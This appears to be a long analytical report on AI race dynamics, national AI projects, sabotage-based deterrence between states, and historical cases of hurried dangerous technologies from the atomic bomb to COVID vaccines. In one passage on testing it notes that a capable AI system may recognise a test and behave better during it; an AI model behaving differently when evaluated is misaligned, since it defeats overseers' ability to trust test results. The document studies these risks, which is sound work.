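A crisis also makes a government more likely to take over AI development. In 2024, before any such crisis, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AI program modeled on the wartime atomic bomb project.

A single national project would end the rivalry between a country's own companies and pool their chips. It might also keep secrets better. Brundage cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out skilled hackers working for a foreign state. A developer's safety work gives little protection if a rival can steal the finished system and run it without the safeguards.

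In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use their own judgment to rate a national project against three alternatives. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a worldwide halt.

| Who controls AI development | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
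| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Rival states that threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, moving from companies to a national project lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people can get hold of the system, but raises the risks of war and tyranny. The risk of losing control of AI stays high. Ending the race between companies does not reduce that risk much if the race between countries continues.

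Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would be very dangerous and concludes that the United States must be far ahead. He argues that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, developers might need to stop for six months to check that they can still control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would finish second.

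He thinks a treaty is fanciful. A government alert enough to take the danger seriously would also see that a delay of months could leave it permanently behind, so each side would be tempted to break any agreement. He proposes instead that the United States and its allies win first and then impose safety rules on everyone else, much as American power backed the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

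Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind this plan defeat it. The plan supposes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But then China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. They see three ways to avoid this danger, and none of them rescues the plan:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
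- The United States might hide the project. That is unlikely to work for something that uses so much power, so many chips and so many well-known scientists.
- China might expect to win the race itself. But then the race is close, and there is no lead to spend on safety.

Chinese spying creates a similar dilemma. The lead disappears if the spying succeeds, but China has more reason to attack if it fails.

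Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which is when AI is hardest to control. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, but with rapid progress, methods that worked on one system may fail on a much stronger one months later. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies. They think this would make a coup much easier, and that a project built quickly and in secret would give the public no chance to prevent one.

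This argument applies only to people who assume that advanced AI will give a decisive advantage. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, have less reason to fear an attack but also much less reason to race, so the case for racing is weaker than it looks on either view.

A lead also does nothing for safety unless whoever holds it uses it to pause. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would care about controlling AI, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the dangers recur long after the first advanced system, so a winner that gave up its whole lead for one pause could have no lead left when the next danger came. War makes the problem worse, because a government fighting for survival will find it hard to stop development for six months while it is ahead.

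What remains of Aschenbrenner's case is his doubt about treaties. Katzke and Futerman answer it with a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

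$$10p > 2p + (1 - p), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

So even an 11% chance that the rival would show restraint would be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, because leaders thought the danger smaller or valued winning more, the required probability would rise to 50%. A crisis could increase the amount of trust needed for restraint while also destroying existing trust.

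### Striking first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack can be a source of stability. In their view, a state is in danger when a rival is close to superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so they expect states to disable one another's most threatening projects. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

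The attacks would escalate, beginning with spying on a rival's AI project. A state could then secretly corrupt the system's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling or power supply, bomb the data center, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The defender has few good options, because a data center would take three to five times as long to build underground. If every government knows this, none will race to build superintelligence, and the standoff gives them time to negotiate inspections.

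One objection is that the threat may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would be enough. Citing RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they also doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change their minds, and the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

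The belief that motivates a strike may also be wrong. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force. The defender can use decoys and move its weapons at random, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack. Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that what leaders believe matters more than the truth, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack.

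Barnett and Scher point out that the standoff also depends on projects being secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. Mueller, by contrast, lists hardening and concealment among the ways to prevent an attack.

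War pushes governments toward Mueller's answer. The Emirates chose scattered, hardened sites to survive ordinary drones and missiles, but such sites would also be harder to sabotage for any other reason. The strikes on Amazon also show that a state already at war may bomb data centers without first escalating through milder steps. A standoff that depends on each side reading the other's moves correctly is therefore least reliable in a crisis, when a routine hacking attempt could look like the start of an attack.

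Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and another contributor to the collection, argues that this danger of misreading makes the long approach to advanced AI the riskiest time, because nobody knows what rivals have or intend. She concludes that a faster approach could be safer. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes that once advanced AI exists, governments could use it to predict how an enemy will interpret a move.

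Halving the uncertain period reduces the total danger only if the danger per month less than doubles. Kreps responds by requiring openness as well as speed, with published test results and visible computing power, but governments in a crisis are likely to hide both. Her historical comparison also has a problem. The United States had the bomb throughout those years and the Soviet Union had it from 1949, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty. She also assumed that advanced AI was 15 to 30 years away, and moving faster can cut more time from a long wait than from a short one. Brundage, by contrast, expected AI to do almost all computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

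### AI after a nuclear war

If a preventive strike did lead to nuclear war, AI development would probably stop for years and then resume, since many people and most technical knowledge would likely survive. Pessimists expect that the remaining powers would be poorer, more frightened and more hostile, and would rush to build powerful AI before their enemies did. Optimists expect that people who had lived through one technological catastrophe would take great care to avoid another.

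How survivors treated AI might depend on what they thought caused the war. If they blamed an accident, such as a false alarm in an automated system, they would have reason to fear the technology. After a deliberate attack, they might have more reason to fear the attacker. They might also set up some form of world government to prevent another war, which could restrain AI too. We have no precedent against which to test these guesses. Even a delay of decades would help only if someone continued the safety research or at least preserved its findings.

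## Technologies built in a hurry

Governments have often built dangerous technologies against a deadline, and the records usually show which safeguards they kept and which they dropped. Writers on AI most often cite the best-documented of these cases.

### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, noticed that an atomic explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth, which could in theory start a fusion reaction in the air or sea that would spread around the world. As Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the group redid the calculations at once. They concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible and that it had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

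Compton later recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than any chance of ending the human race. In the race models' terms, this puts his enmity below 1, even toward Hitler. The check took only a few physicists' time, three years before there was a bomb to test. It shows that people in a desperate race may still look hard at the worst outcome. We don't know what those involved would have done if the answer had been unclear and a better one had taken another year.

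Ord objects to how the wartime project checked the calculation. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the checking had reasons to want the bomb. He compares it with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which Los Alamos scientists had more time and knew more about fusion. They assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the device, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the other form, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Given that error, he doubts that the chance of a serious mistake in 1942 was below 1%. Without breaking secrecy, the wartime project could have told one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently.

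The comparison is a little harsh, because misjudging a bomb's yield is a smaller mistake than missing a way to ignite the atmosphere, and calculations in 1979 confirmed that a nuclear explosion cannot ignite the air or the oceans. But in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Los Alamos physicists who reviewed the argument still called further work on it "highly desirable".

The third counterclaim, that crises slow technology down, was true of the Soviet atomic bomb program during the Second World War but false of the American one. All five major powers that Ord studied had a program. The German invasion in 1941 made the Soviet program a lower priority, and it had about 20 scientists when it revived in 1943. Germany stopped trying for a bomb in 1942. A badly run committee managed the American program for three years, and over the next three the government spent more than a hundred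 times as much on it.

Not knowing how far Germany had got with its nuclear program made the Americans more dangerous. In late 1942 they realized that Germany, if it already had a working reactor, could use radioactive material to poison Allied food. By the middle of 1943 some of the leading scientists were working out which isotopes would make the best poison for the Americans to use. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it. This partly supports Fudenberg and Koh's view that secrecy makes a race worse. But Ord thinks that if the Germans had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, they would very likely have expanded their own program instead of ending it.

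Many of the scientists had joined to get the bomb before Hitler did. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence knew that Germany had no serious bomb project, but the work continued, with the end of the war as the new deadline. According to CERN Courier, few people at the laboratory questioned whether they should continue.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who shared his doubts but stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

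The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Brown argues that they wanted everyone who was not a British citizen out of their delegation because of a quarrel with the Americans over French scientists. If Brown is right, the most famous example of a scientist who stopped when the enemy dropped out of the race did not leave entirely by choice. The colleagues who stayed matter more for the question about crises, because they kept working after the fear that started the project had gone. By then the project had money, staff and momentum of its own.

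The two best-known accidents at Los Alamos came after the fighting. On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks by hand around a ball of plutonium to see how close it would come to a chain reaction. He was the only person working on the experiment. He dropped a brick into the middle, knocked it away and took the pile apart, but he died 25 days later (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2014). Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium. Seven other people were in the room. Slotin was holding two half-shells of metal apart with the tip of a screwdriver when it slipped, and the radiation dose killed him in nine days.

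Neither man was racing an enemy. The laboratory may have learned to work this way during the war and continued after the reason for it was gone. Los Alamos could have stopped hand assembly after the first accident, in August 1945, but did so only after Slotin's death, when it moved the experiments to machines that staff operated from a quarter of a mile away.

### Plutonium at Mayak

The Soviet Union rushed to build an atomic bomb because the United States already had one. It began work on the Mayak plutonium complex in the southern Urals in May 1946, and by August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test, the complex had produced plutonium for weapons. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that Mayak discharged radioactive liquid waste into the Techa River from 1949 to 1956, upstream of 41 villages.

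About 98% of that radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, after the first test had succeeded and the goal had become to build many bombs. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the river, but most had already received the bulk of their dose. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, compared with the two or three a person ordinarily gets each year from natural sources.

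Workers at Mayak also received high doses. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, their average external dose was around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953, compared with at most 5 in the last two decades. They had no personal breathing protection in the years when they inhaled the most plutonium. Doses at Mayak were substantially larger than at Hanford, the plutonium works the United States built during the Second World War. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high exposures to inadequate knowledge of the materials, but that can't be the whole explanation. Standring and colleagues note that Soviet radiation standards dated from 1948, so the plant had rules during the years when its workers got their highest doses.

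On September 29, 1957, a tank of waste at Mayak exploded. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), drawing on A. V. Akleyev and colleagues, reports that the temperature control on tank 14 failed and too little cooling water reached it. The 70 to 80 tons of waste inside kept generating heat until the water had boiled away. According to IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, the plant had maintained the cooling poorly and had left the fault unrepaired for a considerable time. The blast was equivalent to 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT and threw off a concrete lid weighing about 160 tonnes.

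It released roughly seven times as much radioactivity as all the river dumping, though about 90% of it fell close to the site. The rest drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived, and the authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them.

Haste explains the dumping of waste at the Soviet plant at Mayak better than it explains the 1957 explosion there. In 1949 the plant was trying to make plutonium as fast as it could, and the river was the quickest place to put the waste. By 1957 the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for eight years. The explosion happened after a cooling system broke and nobody fixed it, which is a sign of neglect. Ondrejcsik and Vass, in *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster*, blame a series of human omissions. Britain's Windscale reactor caught fire 11 days after the explosion.

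Both sides kept the explosion quiet. The CIA had a clear picture of it by 1960, but Rabl (2012) explains in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that the American documents were long kept from the public to avoid damaging the young nuclear industry or raising questions about Hanford. The West heard of the explosion in 1976 from an émigré scientist, Zhores Medvedev, and Soviet officials released their data only in 1989. Russian and American researchers then spent almost thirty years studying the health of the people exposed. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) report in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* that the American government ended its support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a new crisis cut short research on contamination that an earlier crisis had helped cause.

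### A rocket and a fleet of ships

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing the first flight of the R-16, a missile that could reach the United States. American politicians were warning of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor, while Soviet leaders knew they had only a handful of long-range missiles. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted to launch the R-16 before the anniversary of the revolution on November 7.

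When faults appeared in the fueled rocket, the safe course was to drain it and clear the pad. Nedelin instead had engineers repair it on the pad, still fueled, and sat nearby to hurry them along. On October 24, a wrong setting in the control system fired the second-stage engine above a full first stage. Estimates of the death toll, which includes Nedelin, range from 74 to more than 120. The Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash and maintained that account until 1989.

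A government commission under Leonid Brezhnev found that the managers had been too confident and had made decisions hastily. The haste also failed to produce an early flight, since the R-16 did not fly until February 1961. Precautions that serve the developer's own interest should be the easiest kind to get right, but draining the tanks was one of these, and it was skipped because of a deadline.

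American shipyards during the Second World War look better, even though their failures were far more numerous. They built 2,710 Liberty ships, which were plain cargo vessels, and cut the average building time from about 230 days to 42, partly by welding the hulls instead of riveting them. Some of the ships cracked, a few right through. An official board examined 4,694 welded merchant ships of several types and reported in 1946 that about 970, or one in five, had fractured. Eight were lost and 26 people died.

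The board blamed sharp corners in the design, flaws in the welds and steel that turned brittle in the cold. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue into the next plate. Shipyards rounded the corners of the hatches and added riveted straps to stop cracks, and the failures became rarer while production continued.

Very few engineers understood brittle steel in 1941, so a slower shipbuilding program might have produced fewer ships with the same defect. German submarines sank more than 1,000 Allied merchant ships in 1942 alone. Given those losses, building quickly was justified even though fractures killed 26 people.

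### Sputnik V and the American vaccines

None of these cases has a control group. The COVID-19 vaccines come closer, because two governments faced the same virus in the same months and each wanted to be first.

On August 11, 2020, Russia approved Sputnik V, a vaccine from Moscow's Gamaleya Institute, after trials on 76 volunteers and before the large trial had started. In the United States, President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3. On September 8, nine drug companies, most of them competitors, promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines worked. In October the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, asked developers to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. White House officials had resisted the two-month wait because it ruled out approval before the election.

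Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine prevented roughly 95% of cases in a trial of about 43,000 people, and the FDA authorized it on December 11, 2020. Moderna's prevented roughly 94% in a trial of about 30,000 and was authorized a week later.

Some arithmetic shows what the bigger trials bought. If a serious reaction strikes a share $p$ of people, the chance that it never appears among $n$ volunteers is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

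$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 76 people in which no one has a bad reaction can only rule out reactions more common than about one in 25. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to nearly 22,000 people and a placebo to the rest, which lowers the limit to about one in 7,000. That difference matters to a government planning to inject 100 million people.

The Americans saved time elsewhere, by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This let companies work in parallel on steps they normally take in sequence. The Manhattan Project had saved time in the same way. Ord describes how it pursued every known route to a bomb at once, at enormous expense, and finished two very different designs within three days of each other.

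Sputnik V seems to have been a good vaccine. Interim results from its large trial, in February 2021, showed 92% protection, although outside scientists questioned the data. The early approval therefore harmed few people, if any, but it didn't gain much either. Russia began mass vaccination in December 2020, the same month as the United States. In a Levada Center poll early the next year, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine. Many had distrusted vaccines before 2020, so the early approval doesn't fully explain their reluctance.

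Waiting also did harm. Pfizer announced its vaccine's success on November 9, more than a month before authorization, when over 1,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day. Being strict in an emergency may well lead to deaths, so a regulator needs to be confident that the trust and information it gains will save more lives than are lost.

### Two nuclear navies

The American and Soviet nuclear submarine programs of the Cold War are another pair. The United States wanted a nuclear submarine quickly, and Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover delivered the *Nautilus*, which went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The first Soviet nuclear submarine followed in July 1958. Then both navies hurried to put ballistic missiles on nuclear submarines. The Americans cut a half-built attack submarine in two to make room for missile tubes and commissioned the result in December 1959. The Soviets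 responded with K-19, which entered service in November 1960.

On July 4, 1961, the reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling water in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment and welded one together from spare piping. It worked, but eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. A later inquiry traced the leak to careless welding in the shipyard. Nine men died after a reactor accident on K-27 in 1968, and ten died when another submarine's reactor exploded during refueling in 1985.

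The US Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, and all 228 men aboard them. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, though the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down automatically when the crew badly needed its power.

To save time, Rickover built a full-scale copy of the *Nautilus* power plant while the submarine was still under construction. The copy sat inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert, and in 1953 he ran it long enough for a submarine to have crossed the Atlantic. He could find problems on land first, without cutting any tests. He also interviewed the officers who would run his reactors and controlled their training for three decades.

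Rickover was close to being his own regulator, although people often credit good safety records to independent ones. He held one post in the Navy and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for reactor safety, so he could approve his own requests. Outside advisers reviewed his designs, but the most important factor seems to have been that one person was responsible for both the schedule and the reactor, stayed in the job for 33 years, and would have had to live with the consequences of any accident.

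American habits in general can't explain Rickover's record. In January 1961, six months before K-19's accident, a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far by hand. The Army's reactor program was under the same commission as Rickover's but was much more loosely organized.

The Soviet Union was behind when it built Mayak, the R-16 missile and the submarine K-19. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind also took more risks. But all three cases come from the same political system, so we can't use them to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being the Soviet Union.

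### Haste without an enemy

Polio infected almost 58,000 Americans in 1952, and by the spring of 1955 parents were dreading another summer. On April 12, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine had succeeded in a trial of about 1.8 million children. A federal committee deliberated for a couple of hours, and the government licensed the vaccine that afternoon.

Within weeks, children who had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, developed polio. Some of its batches contained live virus, which caused about 40,000 mostly mild cases, left about 200 people with some degree of paralysis and killed ten.

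The big trial could not have caught this, because it had used vaccine from two other companies. It tested Salk's idea, and the failure was in mass production. Government rules did not require manufacturers to report batches that failed their own tests, so officials did not know how often Cutter was finding live virus. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyze monkeys the year before, but her warning never reached the committee. Officials halted vaccinations in May, inspected the manufacturers and tightened the tests.

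In 1976 the US government rushed out a vaccine for a flu pandemic that never came. A new swine flu had infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. President Ford's advisers remembered the pandemic of 1918, and in March he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress made the government liable instead. About 45 million people got the vaccine between October and December. It caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the program. Several hundred vaccinated people had developed the syndrome, and about 30 of them died.

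By the formula above, investigators would have needed some 300,000 volunteers to be fairly sure of seeing even one such case, so taking more time over testing would hardly have helped. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, concluded that officials were wrong to tie the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and to set no date for asking whether the epidemic was coming. Officials could have made the doses and stored them while they waited to see whether it came.

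The two vaccine cases show that a deadline can do harm even when there is no rival. They also weaken the claim that hostility makes haste dangerous, since the pressure came from ordinary concern for children and voters.

### Famous disasters are a poor sample

We can't conclude from Mayak, Nedelin and K-19 alone that urgency causes deadly accidents. People remember these projects because they went wrong, and large new technologies of that period were very often built urgently, whether they went wrong or not.

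Let $h$ be the share of projects that were hurried, $r_1$ the disaster rate among them and $r_0$ the rate among the rest. The share of disasters that come from hurried projects is

$$\frac{h\,r_1}{h\,r_1 + (1-h)\,r_0}$$

Suppose 80% of big, dangerous projects were hurried. If haste made no difference to the risk of disaster, 80% of the disasters would still come from hurried projects. If haste doubled the risk, 89% would. In a collection of ten famous disasters, that is the difference between eight and nine coming from hurried projects, which is too small for a historian to detect.

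A full count of accidents is better evidence than a list of memorable ones, and the count for one kind of nuclear accident is nearly complete. Plants that process plutonium and enriched uranium have reported 22 accidental chain reactions, 13 of them in the Soviet Union or Russia and seven in the United States, with nine deaths in all. None happened in the first decade, when the rush to build the bomb was at its height but the plants handled little material. Around 1960, when production was far larger, the Soviet Union and the United States each had about one a year. From the mid-1960s the rate fell to about a tenth of that.

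The arms race continued after the mid-1960s, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another twenty years, but managers hired specialists in the hazard and replaced tanks whose shape made a chain reaction possible. Nearly all the Soviet tanks had been of that kind, because they gave the highest output, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. So, after people had died, two hostile states became about ten times safer while they went on competing.

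Projects also fail in peacetime. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a freezing morning in January 1986, against the advice of engineers who feared that rubber seals would stiffen in the cold, and seven astronauts died. The presidential commission blamed NASA's decision-making and an ambitious flight schedule, which no enemy had forced on the agency. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded three months later had control rods that could briefly raise its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Soviet designers had known about this for years but had not properly warned the people who ran the plants.

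Chernobyl suggests that in several of the cases, secrecy and weak oversight caused the harm that is blamed on speed. In the matched pairs, both sides were in a hurry, but the careful side had someone with the authority to insist on tests, the FDA in one pair and Rickover in the other. At Mayak and on the launch pad, nobody outside the program could object, and few people inside dared to.

Crises are a large part of why governments keep secrets and overrule inspectors, however, so this explanation is not entirely separate from the effect of crisis. If war leads to secrecy and secrecy leads to accidents, then war is still a cause of the accidents, and a comparison that held secrecy constant would leave out some of the harm. These cases suggest that urgency is dangerous mainly because it weakens oversight. A country that can protect its inspectors in an emergency avoids much of the danger. The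 United States did protect them in 2020, an election year, despite pressure from the president.

### How far the cases apply to AI

In some ways, AI development closely resembles the development of the atomic bomb. Rivals are hurrying, outsiders see little of the work, and the people who judge whether a system is safe often want to release it. Ord points out that a confusion from early nuclear research has already recurred in AI. In 1939 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both wanted to be "conservative" about the chain reaction, but Fermi meant playing down the chance that it would work, while Szilard meant assuming it would and taking precautions. Ord has heard AI developers and safety researchers misunderstand each other in the same way about how fast AI will progress.

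The arithmetic of clinical trials also applies to AI testing. A developer that runs 30,000 tests without a failure can rule out a failure rate above about one in 10,000. At that rate, a system that answers a billion requests a day could still have 100,000 daily failures. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. Unlike a volunteer's immune system in a trial, a capable AI system may recognize a test and behave better during it.

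Other features make AI easier to handle. A company can withdraw or correct a faulty model within hours, while nobody could take back the swine flu vaccine or clean the Techa River. Customers and journalists also watch AI companies as they compete, a scrutiny Mayak never faced. In 2022, Ord's list of differences between AI and the atomic bomb project included that the world was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies were not weapons, and that private companies might lead instead of national programs. All of these could change in a crisis, and each change would make AI development more like the bomb project.

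The most important difference between these cases and AI is the scale of the possible harm. Every disaster in this section left survivors who could investigate it, and most of the safety improvements came from those investigations, from remote handling at Los Alamos to rounded hatches on ships. That method fails if no one can recover from the first serious loss of control over AI. Only Teller's question about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere had stakes that large, and scientists checked it first using well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a new system will accept correction, so a team that stopped to ask a similar question about AI could not settle it with a few weeks of calculation.

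## What happens when alliances weaken

The Windscale reactor that caught fire in October 1957 was part of a program that Britain ran alone because its closest ally, the United States, had stopped sharing nuclear information. The break came in 1946, a year after the two countries had won the Second World War together.

### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain had a serious atomic bomb project before the United States did, but couldn't afford to finish it during the war. At Quebec in August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to combine the two countries' work. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to outsiders.

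The Quebec Agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew of it when they wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The Act put American nuclear work under a civilian commission and banned sharing "restricted data" with other countries. It made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped produce the data. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that year had strengthened the case for secrecy.

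British ministers saw a return to the American isolationism of the 1920s and feared they might have to face an aggressor alone. In January 1947 a small committee of them decided to build a bomb. The loss of American nuclear cooperation was only part of the reason. Prime Minister Clement Attlee had set up a committee on the subject four days after Hiroshima, and the military chiefs recommended a British bomb in July 1946, shortly before President Truman signed the McMahon Act, although the Americans were already sharing very little by then. Prestige also mattered. William Penney, who led the bomb's design, thought a country had to make one to count as a first-class power. Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even with American help, but would have had less to work out for itself.

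The plutonium came from two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, which started up in 1950 and 1951. The American reactors at Hanford used water for cooling. Copying them would have required a remote site with very pure water and might have delayed the project by two years. British engineers also worried that a water-cooled reactor could run out of control if it lost its water. So they cooled the Windscale reactors by blowing air through each core and out of a tall chimney.

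The graphite that made up most of the core stores energy when neutrons strike it, and can later release that energy as a burst of heat. The British had little experience of this. American scientists had warned that such a release could happen and could even start a fire, so the break in cooperation had not stopped every safety warning, but a warning is much less useful than years of operating records. Windscale's staff improvised by heating the core from time to time to release the energy gradually, but this worked less well each year.

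In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, which used tritium, a form of hydrogen. Talks on a nuclear test ban threatened to end testing within a few years, which left no time to build a new reactor to make tritium. Staff instead loaded one of the existing reactors with lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. After the first hydrogen bomb test disappointed, the designers wanted five times as much tritium. Engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel containers to raise output, which also made the fuel hotter. Technical staff objected to these changes, but managers overruled them.

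On October 7, 1957, operators began another routine heating of the core. Engineers had placed the thermometers to suit the original fuel, so the readings missed the new hot spots and misled the operators into heating the core a second time. On October 10 they opened an inspection hole and saw red-hot fuel. The fire had been burning for almost two days. They tried carbon dioxide, but it had no effect. The next day, with 11 tons of uranium on fire, they pumped in water despite the risk of an explosion, then shut off the air, and the fire went out.

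The chimneys had filters only because John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, had insisted on adding them during construction. Colleagues called them Cockcroft's Folly. The filters caught about 95% of the radioactive dust. Even so, the authorities destroyed milk from 500 square kilometers of farmland for about a month. A 1988 government estimate put eventual cancer deaths at about 100, but a 2024 study of people who had been children in the area found no increase in thyroid cancer.

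When nuclear cooperation with the United States broke down, Britain had to learn about its reactors alone. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan later censored the official inquiry's report, partly because he feared that its findings would damage his attempt to restore that cooperation. The full version came out only in 1988.

Macmillan got his nuclear agreement with the United States in July 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, six days before operators found the Windscale fire, and the launch frightened Washington into wanting much more scientific help from its allies. Britain had something to offer because it had tested a working hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. This supports the counterclaim that crises produce agreements, though this one came too late to prevent the fire.

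From 1959 Britain and the United States traded British plutonium for American tritium and enriched uranium. This trade is the best evidence that the break between them contributed to the fire, because tritium production had overloaded the reactor. If the trade had started five years earlier, Britain could have had its hydrogen bomb without changing the reactor's fuel. The operators might still have mishandled the reactor's stored energy, which had caused trouble before anyone asked for tritium.

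### Do security guarantees prevent new bomb programs?

One case can't show how often a weakened alliance leads to a new weapons program. Political scientists have studied more widely whether countries under a strong state's protection are less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees reduce a country's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. The effect is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance doesn't measure how many weapons programs the guarantees prevented.

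The main objection is that protected countries differ from unprotected ones in other ways, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose a threatened country has a 30% chance of starting a bomb program, a safe one has a 5% chance, and a guarantee halves the chance. If only threatened countries get guarantees, 15% of protected countries start programs and 5% of unprotected ones do. A researcher who compared only those two rates would conclude that guarantees triple the chance of a program. But if strong states prefer to protect countries that never wanted a bomb, guarantees will look more effective than they are. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, such as a hostile neighbor's army, but adjusting for how much two governments trust each other is much harder.

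Causation may also run the other way. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a country's nuclear program can lead a great power to strengthen its commitment to that country. An ally might therefore start a program partly to get better protection, much as Britain's hydrogen bomb helped it regain American cooperation.

The case studies suggest that a security guarantee often has to be paired with a threat to keep an ally from building nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examines West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that the United States may have needed to threaten to abandon the country militarily as well as protect it. Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, notes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way toward a bomb while under American protection.

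South Korea's nuclear weapons program followed a visible weakening of its alliance with the United States. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country, and President Park Chung-hee began secret work on a bomb. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military support, and Park canceled it in early 1976.

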